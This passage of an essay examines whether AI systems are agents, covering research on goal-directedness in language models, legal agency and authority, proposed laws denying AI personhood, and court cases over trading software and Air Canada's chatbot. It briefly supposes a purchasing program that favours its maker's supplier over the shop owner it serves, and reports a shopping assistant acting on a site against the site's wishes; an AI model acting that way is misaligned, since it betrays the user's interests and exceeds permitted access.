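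Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning the set of features an observer considers. Consider a program that learns to play noughts and crosses. Its habits look fixed to someone who watches a single game, but someone who watches a hundred games sees them change, and so sees an adaptable system. A programmer who reads the code may see one unchanging rule for updating a list of numbers, and at that level the program is not adaptable.

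A simple refrigerator thermostat is interactive, but it changes state only in response to the temperature, and its rule never changes. A thermostat with a clock that lowers the temperature at night has some autonomy in this sense. If it also learns when its owner opens the door and adjusts its schedule to match, it meets all three criteria at the level of the owner's observations.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think that definitions based on outward capacities count too many systems as agents. They sort systems by how they process information. The lowest class only reacts to inputs, the middle class also has a memory but follows fixed rules, and the highest class changes its own rules as a result of its activity. They hold that only systems in the highest class can be agents, but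 that being in it is not sufficient. This rules out on/off thermostats, although they put the classical on/off thermostat in the lowest class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are also on/off devices, in the middle one.

Kagan and colleagues also object that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it is no longer an objective feature of a system. But their own classes may face the same problem. Whether the noughts-and-crosses program changes its rules or only its memory depends on whether we count the stored numbers as part of the rules. Kagan and colleagues would need a principled way to decide which description is correct.

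A defender of relative agency can reply that although we choose the variables in a model, an experiment then determines whether the system adapts. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on those variables. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his grass with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may have plenty in a model that includes his walks around the garden.

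This reply makes relative agency defensible, but it doesn't determine which model to use. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid blame could choose one that left out its own design decisions. To assign responsibility, we need a reason to include or exclude the designers, and the algorithm cannot provide one.

### Acting for reasons

Another way to separate agents from mere causes is to look at how a system chooses its actions. Patrick Butlin argues that some reinforcement-learning systems act for reasons in a minimal sense. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung reports this argument and disputes how much it shows.

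Butlin's argument concerns *model-based* systems. A model-free system learns the value of each action in each situation, such as "turning left at the fountain is good", without representing why. A model-based system represents what each action is likely to lead to and how valuable each result would be, and uses both to choose. Psychologists test for the same difference in animals by training a rat to press a lever for food and then making that food unpleasant to it. A rat that acts out of habit keeps pressing for a while, but one that presses for the sake of the food stops.

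Butlin argues that a model-based system acts for reasons because it represents, and acts on, facts that count in favour of one action over another. These are facts about what would follow from its actions, and which action they favour depends on the system's goals. For a robot whose goal is to recharge, for example, the fact that turning left leads to the charging station counts in favour of turning left.

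Dung accepts that such systems have this kind of control but thinks acting for reasons often means more. When you reach for a cup, your brain may predict the results of possible movements and select one using calculations you can neither experience nor reflect on. If calculating outcomes were enough, these calculations would count as acting for reasons. Dung therefore requires that the reasons belong to the system as a whole. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them.

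Butlin grants that philosophers often have something more demanding in mind, so he and Dung disagree less than they first appear to. The charging robot has a reason in the sense that something in it represents a fact that favours its action, but it lacks one in Dung's sense if it cannot consider whether recharging is a good reason to turn left. A further question is whether genuine intentions must also involve felt states.

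### A profile instead of a verdict

Dung uses this richer sense of acting for reasons as only one of five dimensions of agency. A system can score high on some and low on others, and the result is a profile, not a yes or no. Dung doesn't rate a refrigerator thermostat, but we can apply his definitions to it and compare it with a language model that has no tools:

| Dimension | What it measures | Refrigerator thermostat | Language model without tools |
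|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and maintaining them despite disturbance; at a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | Minimal | At least minimal, since the goal of predicting text helps explain its behaviour |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt; at a higher level, relying on learning | Minimal, since it starts the motor but learns nothing | None, since it waits for a prompt |
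| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else stepping in | High, within one refrigerator | None, since a person has to act on its text |
| Planning | Making choices that depend on one another over a long time | None | Limited, especially if it carries nothing over between conversations |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, in Dung's sense | None | Disputed |

Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, neither of these systems is more of an agent than the other. Connecting the language model to tools raises its efficacy, because it can then send an email or delete a file itself.

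Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for any agency. He follows Dennett in saying that a system has goals if ascribing them helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. A pocket calculator has no goals because it doesn't persistently seek or maintain any state. Dung counts a refrigerator's thermostat as a minimal agent because it does maintain a state, keeping the food cold even when someone opens the door. The thermostat still fails Kenton and colleagues' criterion when we leave out its designers, because it can't adapt if the motor starts warming the food.

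Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy, although they score high on everything else in the profile. This uncomfortable conclusion is easier to accept if efficacy measures what someone can bring about unaided, not how much their decisions count.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

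A model that fails to reach a goal may be unable to reach it, or it may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that separates the two:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

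Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for sets of three, four and five blocks. The models could measure the blocks any number of times, but each reading had an error of about 10 per cent. The researchers also gave the models the parts of the task separately to estimate their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without doing so. These models are old now. The test also measures only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score may have been balancing that goal against speed because it was trained to finish quickly.

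Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in more detail in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model saw a text map of a square grid with walls and had to reach a goal one step at a time. The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7 to 15 squares a side, and six wall densities. For each combination, they generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs.

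The model chose optimal steps less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser. But when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start with the goal, its performance did not change significantly. So the model was not just following a habit such as moving towards the top right. These changes resemble moving the mouse's cheese, except that the map showed the model where the goal was each time, so it did not need to learn a new rule.

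The researchers then put a key in the grid. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It made few mistakes, but 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

In another grid, two paths to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent without a key, but with about a hundred pairs of runs the difference could be chance. Picking up the key looks like a habit, perhaps learned from descriptions of games in which keys matter.

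Arghal and colleagues also used small programs called probes to try to read the model's position, the goal's location and the model's planned moves from its internal activity. They recovered a rough map, and the model's actions broadly agreed with it. This is evidence that the model represents something about where it is going. But a probe can recover information that a model does not use, so recovering the map does not by itself show that it guides the model's choices.

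### The objection from living things

These experiments assume that a goal written in a prompt can become a goal of the model. Some philosophers and biologists deny that a machine can have goals of its own unless it maintains itself as organisms do. A bacterium has to find food and avoid poison to stay alive, so what counts as success for it depends on the kind of thing it is, whether or not anyone takes an interest in it. If a refrigerator's thermostat fails to keep food cold, the owner is worse off, but the thermostat continues to exist as before.

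In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) discusses a related account by Barandiaran and colleagues. They require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings and to actively regulate its exchanges with them according to norms it generates itself. A single cell meets these conditions, but Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that artificial systems do.

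Longin replies that AI systems meet all three conditions. They have to distinguish themselves from their environment to interact with it, they use computational resources to change it, and they pursue goals such as minimising error or maximising reward. The last part of this reply is weak because the condition requires a system to generate its own norms, and Longin says that people program these goals into the systems.

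A better reply is to question whether living things set their own goals in any sense that machines could not. Natural selection gave bacteria the tendency to seek sugar, much as training gives a program its tendencies. The objector can answer that it doesn't matter where the tendency came from, because a bacterium keeps itself in existence by following it and a program doesn't. But people also pursue goals that do nothing to keep them alive, such as the cause behind a hunger strike, and these goals are as genuine as the bacterium's. Self-maintenance may explain how goals first arose in nature, but that doesn't mean every system with goals must maintain itself.

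The objector could still say that only a living being can take up such a cause. That claim about what underlies all goals needs its own argument. MacDermott and colleagues reverse the order of explanation. They treat self-preservation as one of several dimensions of agency, which matters because a system that stops existing can't keep pursuing its goal. In their view, a navigation system is somewhat goal-directed even though it has no drive to preserve itself.

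Even if the objection succeeds, some possible machines could still be agents. Dung argues that an account of agency should not rule out other materials or origins in advance, since denying agency to an AI that behaved and functioned exactly like a human would be implausible. Such a machine would have to seek energy and repair its own damage, so a defender of the biological view could accept it as an agent.

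### Goals in a functional duplicate

A functional duplicate of the mouse would change direction when the cheese moved, as the original does. Kenton and colleagues' criterion doesn't require conscious experience. They say the mouse must be "aware" of the change, by which they mean that it can learn about it, for example from repeated trials. The duplicate also meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria, which concern only changes of state and the rules for them.

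Kagan and colleagues hold that systems with the same informational properties deserve the same description, so they would have to put the duplicate in the same class as the original. On their account, even an unconscious process would belong in the highest class if it changed its own rules. They suggest that a form of blindsight, in which people respond to things they do not consciously see, may be processing of the middle class, below what agency requires, because they take the processing rules to be fixed.

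Butlin's model-based system represents outcomes and their values. A duplicate can do both if "value" means whatever guides the choice rather than a pleasant feeling. Dung deliberately leaves experience out of his five dimensions. He grants that people sometimes make a reason their own by consciously calling it to mind, but he relies on the ability to represent, assess and revise reasons, which a duplicate also has. He leaves open whether the laws of nature allow a being without experience to have full agency.

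Under the biological objection, whether a duplicate of a bacterium or a person has goals depends on what goals require. If maintaining itself is enough, the duplicate has goals, because it takes in food, repairs itself and dies if it fails to do so. Some people who press the objection may mean that survival has to *matter* to the organism in a felt way. In that case the duplicate has no goals, but neither does a bacterium, unless bacteria have feelings.

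## Acting for another: what the relation requires

A literary agent looks for a publisher because her novelist wants one, and a thermostat keeps food cold because the refrigerator's owner wants it cold. Both act for someone in Johnson and Noorman's sense, but the thermostat only performs a task. The literary agent can also represent the novelist, which requires much more.

### Doing a task and representing someone

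A traffic light does the work of the police officer who used to stand at the crossroads. Johnson and Noorman take this example from Latour, who held that engineers delegate the work to the light by building their intentions into it. To act for someone in this way, a thing only has to do what that person would otherwise do or want done. If your neighbour waters your plants while you are away, he does a task for you, but his watering doesn't count as your act.

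Some acts count as another person's. When a literary agent with the right authority accepts a publisher's offer, the novelist has accepted it, even if she was asleep at the time. *Understanding Agency* (2019), an article on English law, defines a legal agent as someone who has the power to exercise at least one of the principal's own powers. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. The novelist has the power to sell the rights to her novel, and her agent can use that power for her. If a landlord owes a tenant a repair and sends a plumber to make it, the plumber is not the landlord's agent by this definition, because he performs the landlord's duty without using any of the landlord's powers.

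A representative need not take over work that the principal used to do. For example, a director signs for a company, which cannot sign anything itself.

Software now does many tasks that people used to do on each other's behalf. In Tollon's example, an investor once had to phone a stockbroker, who found a seller and made the trade for her. Now she buys the shares on an online platform. We could say that the platform represents her as the broker did, since she ends up owning the shares either way, or that she makes the trade herself and uses the platform as she once used the telephone. The second description fits less well if she gives a trading bot a few parameters and it chooses the trades, because she never decides on any particular purchase. To settle whether the bot represents her, we need to know what makes one party's act count as another's.

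### Hobbes and Ludwig on representation

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes explained representation through authority. One person, the "author", gives another, the "actor", the right to act for him. An agreement the actor makes under that authority binds the author as if the author had made it himself. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone.

Hobbes thought that people could represent things, such as a bridge or a hospital. An overseer can hire masons for a bridge, but his authority has to come from the people who own or govern it, because a bridge can't authorise anyone. By the same reasoning, a program couldn't authorise anyone to act for it. This doesn't rule out a program acting for someone else, which is what people now want programs to do.

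In *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), Kirk Ludwig argues that a group can announce something when only its spokesperson speaks because its members have accepted rules under which her words, spoken in that role, count as the group's announcement. The rules of chess similarly make moving a piece of wood count as castling. Because the members give the spokesperson her role, the announcement expresses their agency as well as hers.

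A company could adopt a rule that whatever its program publishes on a certain page counts as the company's announcement. People often give things a status by such rules, which is how a banknote counts as money although it understands nothing. But a banknote doesn't do anything in its role, whereas a spokesperson speaks intentionally. The program acts for the company if it resembles the spokesperson, but if it resembles the banknote, the company acts by means of it. The rule would work in either case, so it isn't enough to establish that the program acts for the company.

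### The conditions of legal agency

Lawyers have worked out the conditions for representation in more detail. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules, defines agency as the relationship that arises when a principal shows that she agrees to have an agent act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. The relationship is also *fiduciary*, which means that the agent has a duty of loyalty to the principal.

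The principal must show her assent, so a novelist's private wish for an agent is not enough. The agent must also consent, which can be done by starting work. Acting on the principal's behalf means more than benefiting her. A bookshop that buys copies of the novel and resells them at its own risk helps the novelist but acts on its own account.

The principal's control consists mainly of rights. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that she must be able to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. She need not use these rights often, and the agent may know far more about publishing than she does.

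Loyalty involves several narrower duties. Unless the principal agrees after learning the relevant facts, an agent may not take a benefit from the other side in a deal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for her own purposes. Desai and Riedl explain that a general duty of loyalty is useful because no principal can list in advance everything an agent should and shouldn't do.

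Legal agency requires an agent to *owe* loyalty, whether or not she behaves loyally. A literary agent who takes a secret payment from a publisher breaches her duty because she is still the novelist's agent. A machine that always favoured its user would behave like a loyal agent, but that wouldn't show that it owed the user loyalty.

Not every legal system requires all these conditions in every case. *Understanding Agency* finds that English law also recognises someone as an agent when they have to protect a principal's interests in an emergency, as ships' masters sometimes did for cargo owners. In such cases, the principal may never have consented.

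### Actual and apparent authority

An agent has *actual authority* for an act if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to do it. Desai and Riedl illustrate this with an assistant whose employer hands him a document at 3 p.m. It must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The employer says it is urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant could send it with the US Postal Service for $75, UPS for $100 or FedEx for $150, and he chooses FedEx. Nobody told him he could spend that much, but given the urgency he could reasonably think his employer would approve. He therefore probably had the authority, and the employer must reimburse him if he paid out of his own pocket.

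An agent has *apparent authority* if a third party reasonably believes that she can act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal communicated. Suppose the novelist tells a publisher that her agent handles all her contracts, but privately tells the agent to accept nothing below $20,000. If the agent accepts $15,000, the contract binds the novelist, because the publisher had no way of knowing about the limit. The agent has broken her duty to stay within her actual authority, so the novelist can bring a claim against her.

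Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, while apparent authority depends on what the third party believes and what the principal did to cause that belief. The Restatement even allows "an agent or other actor" to have apparent authority. Apparent authority would therefore be easier to extend to machines, since we wouldn't first have to decide whether they have beliefs.

An agent may also appoint a subagent, but only if she has the authority to do so, and she answers to the principal for what the subagent does. This matters for language-model agents because one program often hands part of a task to another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that people usually direct an AI agent but that another AI system could. A machine could therefore be a principal in their sense, but not in Hobbes's sense, which requires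 someone able to grant the authority that is passed along.

### A literary agent and a purchasing program

Suppose a shop owner gives a purchasing program access to her account with a supplier and tells it to keep the shop stocked with printer paper. The program runs on a language model, compares prices and places orders without asking her. We can compare it with the literary agent condition by condition:

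| Condition | Literary agent | Purchasing program |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's assent | The novelist asks her to sell the book | The owner sets the program up and tells it what to buy |
| Agent's consent | She agrees to take on the work and its duties | It starts working, but takes on no duties |
| Acting on the principal's behalf | She seeks a contract for the novelist | It seeks paper for the shop |
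| Control | The novelist can instruct or dismiss her | The owner can change its instructions or switch it off |
| Loyalty | She owes it, and may have to pay if she breaks it | It may favour the owner, but owes her nothing |
| Actual authority | Depends on what she reasonably believes the novelist wants | Disputed, since it may have no beliefs |
| Apparent authority | The publisher reasonably believes that the novelist authorised her | The supplier reasonably believes that the owner stands behind the orders |

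The program does well on the conditions that concern the principal, but it fails on consent and loyalty, largely because it cannot owe anything in law. An agent who consents takes on duties, and nobody could hold the program to them even if it produced the words "I agree". An English textbook that *Understanding Agency* cites adds that a child must understand enough to consent to the agency and to do the act required. A language model might pass a test of that understanding and still have no duties.

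Loyalty is a practical problem even though the program owes none. If a paper supplier built the program, it might choose that supplier's paper when another brand was cheaper, which would benefit the supplier but not the program. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and third parties, which are both central to agency law. Desai and Riedl want developers to include loyalty and conflicts of interest in *value alignment*, the attempt to make a system's objectives match what people want. This could make the program act in the owner's interest, but if it didn't, she would still have to complain to a company or a person.

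None of the conditions in the table mentions experience. A functional duplicate of the literary agent would agree to the work, follow instructions and tell the novelist about conflicts of interest. She would also have actual authority if Semler is right that a being without experience can have beliefs. Even if Semler is wrong, the publisher could rely on the duplicate's apparent authority, which doesn't depend on her state of mind.

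### Tasks without responsibility

Johnson and Noorman argue that machines act for people only in a metaphorical sense. When one person delegates to another, she usually hands over responsibility along with the task. A novelist cannot specify in advance how her literary agent should respond to every turn in a negotiation, so she relies on the agent's judgement. She can do this because the agent can discuss and revise the goals with her, explain decisions afterwards, and take praise or blame for them.

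Johnson and Noorman hold that when people delegate to an artefact, they hand over only the task. The artefact follows well-defined rules, and people let its behaviour vary only in ways that don't matter to them. For example, a clock's hands may move a few milliseconds too fast or too slow. If they run backwards, we call the clock broken, not irresponsible, and we blame whoever made it. Calling tax software "your accountant" can help explain what it does, but it is a mistake to then expect the software to take responsibility for the tax return.

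Their claim about variation fits clocks better than language-model agents. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who tells a program to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora, with time on the beach and "some cool experiences". The program could carry out this instruction in many ways, and the user cares very much which one it chooses. She gives it the kind of latitude that the novelist gives her agent. The program may also ask her what she can afford and revise the plan when she answers, so some renegotiation is possible.

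Johnson and Noorman are still right that giving the program more latitude doesn't by itself make it answerable. If it books a hotel next to a building site, the user can tell it to do better, but it has no money or reputation of its own to lose. The people who built it and put it to use have to answer for what it does.

Whether "acting for" someone is a metaphor depends on which meaning we have in mind. When it means performing a task for someone, it is literal and doesn't require moral responsibility. A guide dog literally leads its owner across the street for him, although nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible if it makes a mistake. A dishwasher just as literally washes dishes so that a person doesn't have to.

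The argument is stronger for representation, but even there the law partly separates the power to act for someone from responsibility. Under the Restatement, any person can ordinarily have the power to affect another's legal relations, but her own capacity determines how far she takes on duties and liabilities. If a father sends his fifteen-year-old daughter to order paint, she can bind him to pay for it, though she may not owe him everything an adult agent would. So representation doesn't require full responsibility. But the daughter still has some responsibility and a program has none, so Johnson and Noorman could say that the word doesn't literally apply to a program.

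### Surrogate agents

Johnson had earlier given the comparison more weight. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2008), she and Thomas Powers compared computer systems with lawyers, accountants and others who pursue a client's interests. A good lawyer sets aside her own preferences and works for what the client wants, within the rules of her profession. A computer system has no interests to set aside, but it also works towards a user's ends within constraints. On this account, we can judge it by the standards of its role, as we judge a lawyer, and ask whether it did the job badly or broke a rule.

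Tollon's example of a surrogate with a morally important task is automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when it detects something in front. The driver delegates part of her duty of care to the system, and research he cites suggests it could prevent many kinds of crash. As he notes, this doesn't make the brakes responsible for what they do.

Johnson and Keith Miller, as Tollon reports, distinguish models that aim to represent how something works from models that aim only at a useful result. A trading bot is the second kind. It need not reproduce a stockbroker's thinking as long as it makes money within its limits, and it may do better because it thinks differently. Johnson and Miller conclude that doing the same job as a moral agent doesn't make a system a moral agent, since saying so would reduce morality to function. On this view a system can still be a surrogate agent, because a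 surrogate's job is to get a result for the client, but doing a lawyer's work doesn't by itself give it a lawyer's moral standing.

### Programs as legal agents

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that the law should treat some programs as the legal agents of the people who use them. They did not think this required making programs legal persons. Roman slaves could make contracts for their masters, although Roman law did not give them the legal standing of persons.

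Chopra and White's case is largely practical. Suppose the shop owner's program orders 400 boxes of paper when she needs 40. If the program is only her tool, the order is hers, as if she had typed it. If the program is her agent, a court can ask whether the order fell within its authority, given her instructions and what the supplier could reasonably believe. This protects her from some orders she never wanted. It also protects the supplier, since she can't disown an order within the program's authority just because prices have since fallen.

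Critics may object that the program never consented. A defender can reply that disputes over such orders involve only the owner and the supplier, and that neither needs to know whether the program agreed, as long as the owner gave it the authority. This reply works well for authority, but it leaves out part of the Restatement's definition, which also makes the agent a party to the relationship, with duties of its own.

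A program's lack of duties causes trouble when something goes wrong. As Desai and Riedl explain, if a supplier doesn't know that an agent has a principal, the law treats the agent as a party to the contract, and the supplier can demand payment from it. If the agent is a program, it can't pay. The same difficulty arises if the program exceeds its authority and nothing the owner did made the order look authorised. The supplier could usually pursue a human agent, but with a program, either the owner pays for an order she didn't authorise or the supplier bears the loss.

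Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong with AI agents, such as hidden information, too much discretion and disloyalty. But he doubts that the methods principals use to control human agents (rewarding them, watching them and taking them to court) will work with systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

Desai and Riedl draw a different conclusion from similar doubts. They reject treating software as a human agent, and instead use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Engineers can do much of this in an *application programming interface*, the channel through which one program sends requests to another. A supplier could set up this channel to refuse any order from the shop above 50 boxes. A human agent who knows her limit can still exceed it and face the consequences, but the program's order for 400 boxes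 would not go through. This works well where someone foresaw the problem, but deciding who pays for a mistaken order of 45 boxes would still require some rule about authority.

### How the law classes software now

American law doesn't currently treat programs as agents in the Restatement's sense. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the Restatement's official commentary, which holds that a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent and classes programs, along with animals and inanimate objects, as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The commentary qualifies this with "at present", which Powell takes to mean that the rule could change.

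American legislation nevertheless uses the term "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, applies it to programs that act or respond without a person reviewing what they do. Two such programs can form a contract between their users even if nobody looked at the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise prevents anyone from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. These rules make the shop owner's orders valid but treat the program as a tool, with no legal standing of its own.

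Ohio state Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill would also stop them from marrying, owning property, holding leadership positions in businesses and bearing liability. WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026) adds that they could not be employees or employers.

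Claggett's main aim in the Ohio bill, which would also ban AI marriage, is to keep people liable. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to end "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. Signal Ohio reports that the bill would make developers legally responsible for harm their systems cause directly or indirectly. This fits what Johnson and Noorman want, since it would stop people from handing responsibility over to a machine.

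The bill has not become law. It had hearings in an Ohio House committee, which Claggett chairs, but the committee had not sent it to the full House by April 2026. In November 2026 he said that none of the committee's eight AI bills, including a measure against AI marriage, was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators had until mid-December to pass anything.

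Other states have taken up the same idea. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports on a bill sponsored by Cody Maynard, who thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He worries that a company whose self-driving car crashes could otherwise blame the car. Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri had passed or considered similar measures. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law in September 2026 to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability.

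### Experience or legal personality?

Agency law doesn't tie personhood to experience. As Powell explains, the Restatement counts as a person any individual, organisation, government body or other entity that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. A Delaware corporation can therefore be a principal or an agent if Delaware law gives it that capacity, although it has no experiences, while a dog, which does have experiences, can be neither. The Ohio bill may suggest that AI systems cannot be legal persons because they don't feel anything, since it declares them nonsentient and denies them personhood together. Meeker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, notes that the declaration would hold for all purposes under Ohio law.

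One objection is that corporations act only through people. When a court asks what a company knew or agreed to, it generally looks for an officer who knew it or agreed to it. If so, the corporate example shows that a holder of legal rights need not have experiences, but it doesn't show that representation could work if nobody involved had any. A company that no human runs would be a better test. Powell describes Shawn Bayern's proposal to create one under American law by forming a limited liability company, leaving it without human members and putting a program in control. The company would be a legal person, and the program could act through it. Legislatures could easily close this route by amending their company laws.

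Powell would go further and recognise some programs as persons directly. He distinguishes automated systems, which need a predictable environment, from autonomous ones, which can handle events that their makers did not foresee. In his view, the Restatement was written with only automated systems in mind. But being able to handle unforeseen events doesn't give a program money to pay damages, so a court would still need someone else to pay them.

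Lawyers have given different kinds of reasons for excluding programs. An article on which the Restatement relies claims that a programmed machine owes no duties, cannot go to court, has no will because it only follows its program, and has no interests of its own. A legislature could change the first two by law, as it did for corporations. The other two concern what the machine is like. If having interests means that things can go well or badly for a being in its own experience, then experience matters to this argument. But corporations also lack interests in that sense, and the law still gives them duties.

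The purchasing program is therefore not currently a legal agent because it lacks legal personality. Even if it felt frustration when a supplier ran out of paper, it would still be an instrument in law, as a dog is. Conversely, a functional duplicate of the literary agent who was born to human parents would count as an individual, and publishers would sign contracts with her without asking for proof that she had experiences.

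## Programs that act for people: disputes and experiments

The shop owner's purchasing program is imaginary, but courts have had to decide who answers for real programs that traded, advised customers or went shopping. In three of these disputes, they attributed what the program did to a person or a company:

| Program | Principal | Task | What it did | Whose act it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2C2's trading software | B2C2, a trading company | Placing orders on a cryptocurrency exchange | Sold at about 250 times the market rate | B2C2's |
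| The exchange's own software | Two traders who had borrowed from the exchange | Closing their positions if they might not repay | Bought at that rate | The traders' |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Air Canada | Answering customers' questions | Gave wrong advice about a refund | Air Canada's |
| Perplexity's shopping assistant | The user | Finding and buying products | Shopped on Amazon's site against Amazon's wishes | The user's, under computer-access law |

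### Trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. One of its programs placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell there, using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program. The program could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped placing new offers, and over the next six days the number of offers on the exchange fell.

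B2C2 traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely by himself. The software calculated its prices from the best offers already on the exchange. Boonen realised that there might one day be too few offers to calculate from, so he added a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins.

On 19 April the fallback price took effect. Two traders, the firm Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. Because there were so few offers left, the exchange's software classed them as unlikely to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's. In 13 trades they paid about 3,093 bitcoins for 309 ethers. At the market rate, the same amount of ether would have cost

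309 × 0.04 ≈ 12.4 bitcoins

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms, and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract. The majority had four judges, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

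Quoine's main defence was that the traders mistakenly believed they were buying at close to the market price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about one of its terms and the other side actually knows this. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and took unfair advantage. But nobody at B2C2 knew that the trades were taking place. Low and Mik, two legal scholars whom the court quotes, warned that if a company that is unaware of its trades cannot know about the other side's mistakes, then anyone who trades by program is immune from this defence.

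Quoine wanted the court to imagine that the parties had met on a trading floor just before the trades, and to ask what they would have known. The judges found this artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting. They asked instead whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he wrote the program that only someone acting under a mistake would accept its offer, and whether he meant to profit from that. The judges added that anything he or B2C2 learned later, up to the moment of the trade, would count too, because otherwise a company could notice a mistake and leave its program running.

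The trial judge had accepted that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software working. Boonen had lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He never thought a trade at that price was a real possibility, and he did not know about Quoine's fault, so the trades stood.

The court held that the software had made contracts, which did not require finding that the software had a mind. It compared the case to a car park, where the owner makes an offer by setting up a ticket machine and the driver accepts the offer by putting in money. It also relied on an English case in which software issued insurance policies that bound the insurers before they knew about them.

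Pulsar and Tomita were the people worst served by a program. The program that bought ether for them belonged to Quoine, was meant to get Quoine's loans repaid, and didn't contact them before buying. A human broker in that position would have had an obvious conflict of interest, and would probably have called someone before paying 250 times the usual price.

The court's test also depends on B2C2's software being *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The court could ask why Boonen chose 10. If a language model offered 10 bitcoins for one ether, there might be no programmer who had chosen that number or could explain it. The court could still ask what the company running the model knew before the trade, but it could no longer look for a purpose in the code.

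### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for travel to his grandmother's funeral. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* explains that the chatbot suggested he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduced fare after the trip. It also gave him a link to a page that contradicted this advice. Air Canada refused the refund. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

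Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and it counted the chatbot among them. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) quotes the tribunal member, who took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this a remarkable submission and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

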